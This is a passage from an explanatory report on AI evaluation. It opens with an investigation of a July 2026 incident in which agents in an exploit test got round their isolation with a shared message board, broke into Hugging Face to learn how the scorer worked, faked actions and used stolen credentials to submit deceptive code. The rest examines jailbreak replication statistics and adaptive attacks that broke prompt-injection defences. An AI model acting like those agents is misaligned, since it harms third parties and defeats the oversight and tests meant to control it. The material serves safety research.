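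### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, left more for outsiders to examine because the attacker's developer and the victim were both known and both published accounts. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face.

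OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. It also let METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study risks from AI, examine how the agents had behaved. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Redwood's website carries the same report, so the two groups' work counts as one investigation.

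The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how agents attacked, but not what share of them did. When the investigators raised questions about how the data had been assembled, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board. In all, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a task), and a copy of the board itself. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

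Wijk and colleagues found from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. One or two agents had previously been thought responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

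The investigators also tested whether their data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI gave 13 July as the day of the last meaningful attack, Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts match that date. Hugging Face's statement is especially strong evidence because it is based on the victim's own systems.

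Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, including one it had requested. The investigation did not cover the causes in training, the strength of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

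OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stood by their claims.

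The most serious limitation was the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do much of the reading and judging. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which was too much for three people to read. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the agent reviewing its transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive.

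GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying, but could not rule out that it misled them. This is an unusual case of the shared judge in the earlier calculation, because the model under investigation helped assess the evidence. Message counts come from searching a file and are hard to bias, but accounts of what the agents were thinking relied on Sol's selection and summaries, so they deserve less trust.

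The raw records had weaknesses too. Over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to a system behind the message board, which OpenAI copied on the 20th. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

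OpenAI published its own report on the same day in August. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI said that the METR and Redwood assessment had informed its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so their work does not support what OpenAI wrote about matters outside the seven questions, such as why its safeguards failed.

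According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller inquiry would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access closer to that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, by law if companies would not agree. Investigators with those powers could pursue the questions that OpenAI put out of scope, and OpenAI could not edit their answers.

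## When a repeated attack result counts as the same

A team that repeats a jailbreak study will rarely get exactly the same success rate, even with an identical setup, because a model's answers vary from run to run and each team sees only a sample of them. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement. They can use a fixed tolerance, overlapping confidence intervals, a significance test or the ranking of several attacks, and these criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same results.

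### Tolerances, intervals, tests and rankings

A fixed tolerance is the easiest criterion to apply. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tried a published jailbreak on newer models. Young counted a success rate within 5 percentage points of the original as a sign that the attack still worked, and a rate more than 10 points lower as a sign that models had become safer. A result 7 points lower would have indicated neither. A tolerance also needs to specify whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. If the original rate is 80%, a repeat that gets 71% is within 10 percentage points of it but not within 10% of it.

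A tolerance ignores how many attempts lie behind each rate, whereas a confidence interval depends on it. A good choice for small samples is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

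Suppose a paper reports 40 successes in 50 attempts, or 80%. The formula gives 0.779 ± 0.109, an interval of about 67% to 89%. A reader who sees only "80%" would probably think the estimate was much more precise than that.

Now suppose a second team makes 50 attempts and succeeds 31 times, which is 62%. That is below the original interval, but it doesn't by itself show that the replication failed. If the underlying rate were exactly 80%, a team would get 31 or fewer successes only about one time in 400. But the 80% is only an estimate. The original team may have been lucky, and the second team's figure is just as noisy. The original interval describes the underlying rate and doesn't account for noise in the repeat, so a repeat of the same size will land outside it roughly one time in six even if nothing has changed.

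Comparing the two intervals is fairer. The repeat's interval runs from 48% to 74%, so it overlaps the original's between 67% and 74%. A significance test compares the results directly by calculating the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both teams were sampling from the same underlying rate. For 40 and 31 successes out of 50, a standard z-test gives 0.047, just below the usual 5% threshold, while Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, gives about 0.08, so the verdict depends on the choice of test. The table applies the criteria to this repeat and to two others with nearly the same rate but different numbers of attempts.

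| Repeat of an original 40 in 50 | Within 10 points? | Do the intervals overlap? | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 (60%) | No | Yes, 31–83% against 67–89% | p ≈ 0.22 |
| 31 in 50 (62%) | No | Yes, 48–74% against 67–89% | p ≈ 0.08 |
| 310 in 500 (62%) | No | No, 58–66% against 67–89% | p < 0.02 |

Overlapping intervals and significance tests make it too easy for a small repeat to count as agreement. A replicator who runs only ten attempts will usually appear to confirm the original result, because so few attempts can rarely contradict it. A team that wants to claim agreement should calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates and check that all of it lies within the tolerance. If the original rate is 80% and the repeat's is 62%, with 50 attempts each, the interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 35 points. At rates around 80%, each team needs more than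 120 attempts to show agreement within 10 points, even if their results are identical.

If both teams used the same 50 requests, they can compare the results request by request. Suppose nine requests that worked in the original study failed in the repeat, and none went the other way. The p-value would be about 0.004. If instead 14 requests stopped working and 5 started, the totals would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.06. The second team can make this comparison only if the first published its result for each request.

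The fourth criterion is the ranking. A repeat that puts the attacks in the same order supports the claim that one beats another, even if all the rates have moved. Errors that shift every attack's rate by a similar amount, such as a judge that is too generous to all of them, don't change the ranking, but errors that affect some attacks or models more than others can. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that its inventors scored with two judges. Under a fixed rule, it worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the order of the two models reversed.

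### Whether two rates estimate the same thing

These criteria all assume that the two studies measured the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers can meaningfully compare two success rates if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each study's figure is a good estimate of its own underlying probability (measurement validity). That probability depends on the success criterion, the requests and the attack conditions. It also depends on how a study turns several attempts at one request into a single success or failure, which papers often leave out.

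Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, while an established attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. Huang and colleagues drew one response to each request for GCG. For their own method they drew 392, 8 under each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one for the judge. With 392 draws, a request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one. The 89% therefore estimates how often at least one of many answers is harmful, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer is, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

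Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on the same 100 requests, taking 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% for nearly all the settings. The chance that at least one of the 49 responses was harmful rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make the model more vulnerable. The settings mostly made the responses more varied, which helps an attacker who can collect many of them. A repeat that scored only one response could therefore get 20% where the original reported 89%, and both figures would be correct.

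Measurement validity depends heavily on the judge. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$E(\text{attack success rate}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. It reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. Repeating an attack with the original judge on a different model can therefore show a 14-point gap even if the models are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova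 and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, and note that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

Two studies can also agree on a number that means little. A widely cited jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues uses 160 supposedly harmful requests, including a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering only one would clearly break the OpenAI policy the category relied on. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A second team using the same ten requests might get the same success rate, which would show that both had measured the same thing but would be little evidence about safety.

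### The best of many attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 3.5%, the chance that at least one of $K$ = 50 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.965^{50}$, or about 83%. An attack that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore have a reported success rate of 83%, and that rate would fall to about 51% in a replication that allowed only 20 attempts.

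The comparison by Chu and colleagues covers 17 jailbreak methods and counts a request as broken if any of about 50 attempts works, but it gave its baseline, the plain request, only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 to each of the same 160 plain requests, at a high temperature, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. (The main text of their paper says this was the 7-billion-parameter version, but the appendix says 13 billion.) The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, plus or minus 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little. The result still suggests that a new jailbreak should count as an advance only if it beats repeating the plain request.

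The 3.5% is the chance per attempt that would produce 83% over 50 attempts if all 160 requests were equally hard, but they almost certainly weren't. Chu and colleagues reported that 31% of the plain requests succeeded on a single attempt with Llama 2. If every request had a 31% chance, 50 attempts would break practically all of them, not 83%. The different judge and temperature may explain part of the mismatch, but a more natural explanation is that the model answers some requests readily and others almost never.

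When requests differ in difficulty, the formula overstates the benefit of extra attempts. Suppose half the requests never work and the other half work 7% of the time. The average chance is still 3.5%, but 50 attempts break only 49% of the requests, and 20 attempts break 38%. Extra attempts help only with the second half, and most of those requests break within the first 20. A second team therefore can't use the formula to convert a published best-of-50 rate into a best-of-20 rate, and needs the result of every attempt at every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. They ran their own experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

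Repeated attempts may also not be independent. If a researcher sets the temperature to zero, the model gives much the same answer every time, so 50 attempts provide little more evidence than one.

### Successes that do not recur

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, but a researcher testing a prompt may need to know how reliably it works. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip maker Qualcomm, count a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict $k$ times out of $k$. If each verdict is independently harmful with probability $p$, the prompt passes with probability $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows.

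One study tested four attacks on five open-weight models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, and two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 served as judges. In all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge compared, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points. For example, the success rate of an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks stayed in the same order by success rate, so a repeat with a stricter rule would fail a 10-point tolerance but pass the ranking criterion.

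PAIR's figures also show that some prompts succeed more reliably than others. If every prompt had a 96% chance of a harmful verdict on each attempt, only 66% would get one ten times in a row. Since 80% did, most of the successful prompts were nearly certain to get a harmful verdict, and a minority accounted for most of the failures. For the same average success rate, this variation lowers a best-of-$K$ rate but raises a rate that requires every attempt to succeed.

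The drop had a narrower cause than the paper's introduction suggests with its description of jailbreak prompts that work in only 5 of 10 attempts. With the judge's temperature at zero, the success rate for ten verdicts was exactly the rate for one in every combination. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the judge's randomness caused the whole decline. If so, the drop of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge's verdict changes, not how often the target model would refuse the same prompt the next time. A researcher can easily address this by setting the judge's temperature to zero or publishing the setting.

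It is hard to say how much weight these figures deserve, because the paper is inconsistent about the size of the experiment. The main text mentions a set of 10 prompts, which with five random seeds would make 50 runs for each combination, but the appendix calculates its confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and 5,000 runs. The success rates in the results section (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all even numbers, as rates from 50 runs must be. The interval for the 80% rate is 67% to 89% with 50 runs, as worked out above, but would be 79% to 81% with 5,000. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to its list of contributions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but the results section reports a fall of up to 54 points, from 86% to 32% for one attack under the ten-verdict rule.

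Monteuuis and colleagues also checked whether commercial models give the same answer each time they receive the same prompt. They sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two versions of Claude at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. A repeated test on a hosted model can therefore give a different result even when the snapshot is the same.

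### Thirty attacks rebuilt by language models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of whether published jailbreaks produce the same numbers when repeated. Language models rebuilt 30 attacks from papers dated between October 2023 and December 2025. One model read each paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan without running it. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

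The models had the text of each paper and, for 22 of the attacks, the original code as well. The other eight attacks had no usable code. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack once under the original conditions, with the same requests, target model and judge where possible, and subtracted the published success rate from their own.

The average difference was +0.26 percentage points, but this understates the disagreement because positive and negative differences cancel. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20. Of the 30 attacks, 24 match the original within a tolerance of 10 points and 18 within a tolerance of 5.

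The agreement is also less even than the overall average suggests. The next table gives averages calculated from the published and reproduced rates for each attack. (Three of the differences that the paper prints don't match those rates, but the overall average does.)

| Group of attacks | Number | Mean difference from the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | +0.26 points |
| Official code available | 22 | +2.0 |
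| Rebuilt from the text alone | 8 | −4.5 |
| Published rate of 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 |
| Published rate below 90% | 15 | +3.7 |

The attacks with code did about 6.4 points better than the attacks without it. With so few attacks, some of them variants from the same paper, the gap could be partly chance. It could also reflect high published rates, since an attack that scored 97% in its paper has almost no room to rise and plenty to fall, and authors may have chosen to publish their luckiest result. Six of the eight attacks without code had published rates of at least 90%. Among attacks with rates that high, the average difference was −2.0 points with code and −5.0 without, so the gap shrinks to 3 points.

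The change of judges doesn't explain the shortfall. For three attacks, all without code, people had judged the original results, while Fang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o. Those three fell short by only 2.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the other five. But the change does make the three comparisons weaker evidence, because a strict judge could hide an attack that was too strong and a generous one could hide a failure.

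A more serious bias comes from the repairs. If an attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, a more capable agent examined the program and tried to fix it, and the system kept the new version only if it scored at least as high as the old one. Repairs to six attacks cut their mean shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Across all 30 attacks, this added about 1.7 points to the average difference from the published rate, which would otherwise have been about −1.5. Looking for bugs after a bad result is reasonable, but attacks that scored too high got no such examination, so errors that inflated their rates stayed in.

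Four attacks had success rates more than 10 points higher in the reproduction than in the original papers. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest increase, from 68% to 88%, partly to stronger retries. Their program was therefore a better attack than the one in the paper, and the 20-point excess is as much a failure to reproduce the published rate as a 20-point shortfall would be. The reproduction matched the published rankings more closely than the rates. Four of the papers contributed two variants of an attack each, and in all four the variant that did better in the paper also did better in the reproduction. However, both variants ran on much the same program, so an error in it would probably have shifted both rates in the same direction.

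In a more direct test of the value of code, the models rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once with the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers reported 77.0%. The code added only about 5 points for two of the attacks, but 48.6 for the most complicated one. Fang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to small choices that appear in the code but not in the papers. They chose these attacks partly because their reproductions had beaten the published rates by the most, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be for typical attacks.

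Code made the attacks stronger but not clearly more faithful. The version with code was 9.3 points above the published average, and the version without it was 10.5 points below. The stronger version is more useful for learning whether the attacks work, but both are about equally poor evidence of whether the published rates were right.

Fang and colleagues also compared four of their programs with the originals on eight features, such as the order of the steps, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16, although one program's rate was 13.5 percentage points above the published one. A program can therefore follow the published method closely and still get a different rate. The team attributes that program's lost marks to changed default settings and additions that don't affect its behaviour. That leaves chance, the model behind the API or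 a detail the check missed as the source of the difference.

### The TEMPEST attack on newer models

A matching result on the original model is weak evidence about other models. TAP, one of the 30 attacks, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o and reached 86% in the reproduction. When Fang and colleagues ran all their attacks on ten models with one judge, TAP had a 0% success rate on the newer GPT-5.1. Researchers may still call a study a replication when it uses a different model.

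*Tempest* (2025), by Zhou and Arel, describes an automated attack that holds several conversations with a model at once and drops the ones that are not making progress. Zhou and Arel reported success on 97% to 100% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. In December 2025, Young repeated the attack on ten models from eight companies, using the same 100 requests for each. It succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on six models, but less often on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B (78%) and GPT-OSS 120B (73%), MiniMax M2 (55%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (42%). The overall success rate was 83.9%.

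By the study's own tolerance, the attack persisted on six models and weakened substantially on four. The tolerance left the zone between 5 and 10 points undefined, but no result fell there. Young concludes that the hypothesis of persistence was supported, though "supported for six of the ten models" would be more exact. If four clear failures don't count against the hypothesis, it would be hard to refute.

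Whether the study is a replication depends on the definition. It meets the National Academies' definition because it collected new data on a similar question, but not ACM's, because it used a modified version of the original code. Nearly every layer of the Tree of Validity changed. All ten target models were new. DeepSeek V3.1 replaced GPT-4 in writing the attacks and also judged the results, and the program could follow six conversations at once instead of five. Only the requests and the core of the program stayed the same.

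The ten models tested included none of the original three, so the results can't confirm or refute the published 97% to 100%. The study is best read as a test of generalisation. One of the original three, Llama 3.1 70B, has open weights, so its snapshot can't change without notice. Running the modified attack on it would have cost little, since the whole study cost about $2,400. A result near 97% would have been a replication, and would also have shown that the changes hadn't weakened the attack.

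Since the attack worked on six models, the program evidently wasn't broken, and the low rates on the other four are more likely to reflect the models than a faulty repeat. But the high rates rely on DeepSeek as the judge, and DeepSeek also wrote the attacks and was one of the ten targets. Young had Llama Guard 3 judge a random sample of 500 conversations again, and the two judges agreed on 78.8% of them. Only DeepSeek rated the answer harmful in 74 cases, and only Llama Guard did in 32. Llama Guard therefore counted 42 fewer successes, which would lower the sample's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Young calls this a conservative bias that strengthens the findings, but it weakens a claim that the attack still works, because the headline figures came from the judge that counted more successes.

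Young's comparison of two versions of Kimi K2 suffers less from these problems. The attack worked on 97% of requests to the standard version, and on 42% when the model reasoned at length before answering. Both rates come from the same program, judge and requests, so they are much more comparable with each other than Young's rates are with those of Zhou and Arel. With 100 requests each, a gap of 55 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The judge might still make different errors on the two versions, and nobody had checked that separately. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, so it would need repeating on others to show that longer reasoning protects models in general.

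## Why repeating a defence's own tests is not enough

A defence claim covers every attacker that its threat model allows. The original tests include only some of those attackers, and a second team that reruns the tests tries the same ones again. Even if the second team reproduces every figure exactly, the claim remains nearly as uncertain as before.

The mild tests in the first section raised a reader's confidence in a defence only from 50% to 53%, and rerunning them would add almost nothing. Suppose instead that the second team designs attacks for this particular defence, and that these attacks break four in five of the unsound defences that passed the first round. If the defence survives, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, and the reader's confidence rises to 85%. Replicating a defence's evaluation adequately therefore means testing the defence independently with adaptive attacks.

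### What no successes in 100 attempts can establish

Defence papers often report that none of their attacks worked. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no successes in 100 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, at 95% confidence. (The two-sided interval used earlier gives 3.6%.) If a second team reruns the test with fresh randomness and also gets no successes, the combined limit falls to 1.5%.

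The rule of three bounds the success rate only for attackers like those who made the attempts. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) tested defences for AI agents and found that one, ICD, had an attack success rate of 0% against three kinds of jailbreak, but 66% against a fourth and 46% against a fifth. If ICD's developers had tried only the first three, 100 times each, the rule would have given an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate.

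A large number of attempts can also make a test seem broader than it is. If 100 attempts consist of five kinds of attack on 20 requests each, they provide strong evidence about those five kinds and little about others. Even if the five were a random sample of all possible kinds and all five failed, that result would be compatible with 45% of kinds working. The kinds tested are never a random sample, and an attacker needs only one that works.

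The same caution applies to much larger tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations by an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held, a filter in ordinary program code that checks each answer before the user sees it, let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate, but it assumes independent attempts, and these all came from one automated system, with each round building on the last. The test is good evidence that this attacker can't beat the filter, but weaker evidence that a human attacker can't.

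### Defences that failed when somebody else attacked them

Researchers first learned this lesson with adversarial examples, inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. The gradient shows which small changes to an image would most affect the classifier's answer, and the usual attacks follow it. Hiding it stopped those attacks but left the classifier vulnerable to attacks designed to get around the hidden gradient.

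*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) listed signs that a defence hides its gradient, and other researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences hide the gradient without displaying the signs. Passing a fixed checklist, like withstanding a fixed set of attacks, therefore does not prove that a defence is sound.

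Telling authors to adapt their own attacks did not solve the problem either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose authors had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all 13. Authors who attack their own defence have usually fixed every weakness they can think of, so they are poorly placed to find the ones that remain.

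Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2025. They tested 12 defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate models that filter text, and secret signals that reveal tampering. For each defence, they chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work and used the original paper's benchmark where they could. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, where more than 500 participants together beat every challenge.

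Re-measured attack success rates were often far higher than the reported ones. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions, but Nasr and colleagues measured 96%. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector that missed almost nothing in the paper's own tests, some of which were adaptive, but it failed every time in the new evaluation.

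In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025) claimed a success rate under 2% only for attacks that involve no optimisation, meaning no automated search for better wording. For attacks that did, they claimed a significant reduction. Nasr and colleagues used such a search and succeeded in every case they tested. This does not contradict the under-2% claim, but that claim would be a poor reason to deploy the defence. Sitawarin, one of StruQ's four authors, was also a main contributor to the paper that broke it. He had no interest in making his own defence look worse than it was, which makes the result more credible.

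The next table shows the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack could query the system up to 800 times per test case, and the median includes only the cases where it succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
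|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Repeating the fixed test would have given PIGuard and MELON a perfect score each time. On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even with no defence in place, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Any defence tested on that model with the fixed attack alone would have appeared to work perfectly. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines this error, in which evaluators credit a guardrail with refusals the model would have made anyway. Using a stronger attack doesn't remove this error, so an independent evaluator also has to test the model without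 the defence.

Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 papers, and Tramèr co-wrote the last two. This overlap would be a concern if readers had to trust the reported rates, but anyone who has the defence can verify that an attack breaks it. Other groups have found the same pattern. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time in 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, and attacks that had rarely worked in fixed form succeeded up to 50% of the time once they could adapt. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its authors stood to gain from these failures. The attack success rates it reports are lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but both studies found that fixed tests had overstated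 the protection.

Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods, BCT and ACT, on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better on the fixed tests. But when an attacker was trained against each defended model, the attack success rate was 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT, the method the paper advocates.

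At least one defence has survived a second team's adaptive test. Progent blocks an agent's actions unless they satisfy a set of rules, and its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it with a small open-weight model that the developers had not used. The average attack success rate over three runs fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack the team wrote by hand to target Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

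That last figure is lower than the rate for the fixed attacks, which is more a reason to doubt the test than to trust the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the fixed attacks, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well, apart from chance. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point, from a weak model and a single attack template, and leave a stronger automated attack for later work.

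Weak adaptive tests are hard to spot because researchers often don't release working versions of their attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives this as the reason it was difficult to compare its attack with earlier ones. The one public attack it used as a baseline broke 2 of 80 test cases, while its own broke 6 with only 25 queries per case, and chance could explain the difference. Adaptive evaluations therefore need to be reported as completely as the defences they test.

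It would also help if evaluating a defence took less work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since set AI agents the task of breaking published image defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the best score on real implementations was 13%, or 21% with a stronger model. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. These general algorithms don't replace an evaluator who studies one defence, but developers who can run such agents have less excuse for testing only against old attacks.

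### The SABRE defence

Defences can also appear strong because of a mistake in the code that tests them. SABRE, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters an image before passing it to a classifier. Its developers reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time on a standard set of small images, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that the true success rate against SABRE was 100%.

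The paper's results included some warning signs. On a speech task, the defended system correctly classified 83.6% of untouched recordings but up to 95.7% of recordings altered to fool it. On images, the defence scored 92.7% in a test that allowed changes large enough to turn any image plain grey, where no classifier should do better than guessing.

The cause was visible only in the code. The test attack was supposed to follow SABRE's gradient, but the evaluation program replaced the gradient with a rough estimate that lacked the information the attack needed. Carlini changed one line so that the attack got the real gradient. Accuracy under attack then fell below 5% on a set of handwritten digits, and to 0% when he ran the attack for longer. It also fell to 0% on the small images.

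A team that only reran SABRE's original code would have repeated its mistake. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now gives badges to artefacts, and according to its *Accepted Artifacts* page for 2026, the committee confirms that they "reproduce the results claimed in their corresponding papers". SABRE's code might well have passed that check, because the faulty line produced the claimed results.

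SABRE's developers accepted that Carlini's change reduced accuracy to 0%, and responded by adding a step that the paper had not described. They told him the step had always been part of the defence and was too minor to mention. Two more versions followed, the last on 4 June 2024. On each of the three versions, a one-line change made the attack succeed almost always on at least one set of images. The last version left out the added step, which the developers had earlier called necessary, but they said this version matched their original experiments. Without modification, the last version scored 100% under an attack for which the paper had reported 93%.

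They also defended their testing, saying they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and considered attacks designed against SABRE to be outside the paper's scope. Carlini answered that the term already had a settled meaning and that the paper never limited its claim to the attacks tested. He is clearly right on the second point, since the paper described SABRE as about as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones.

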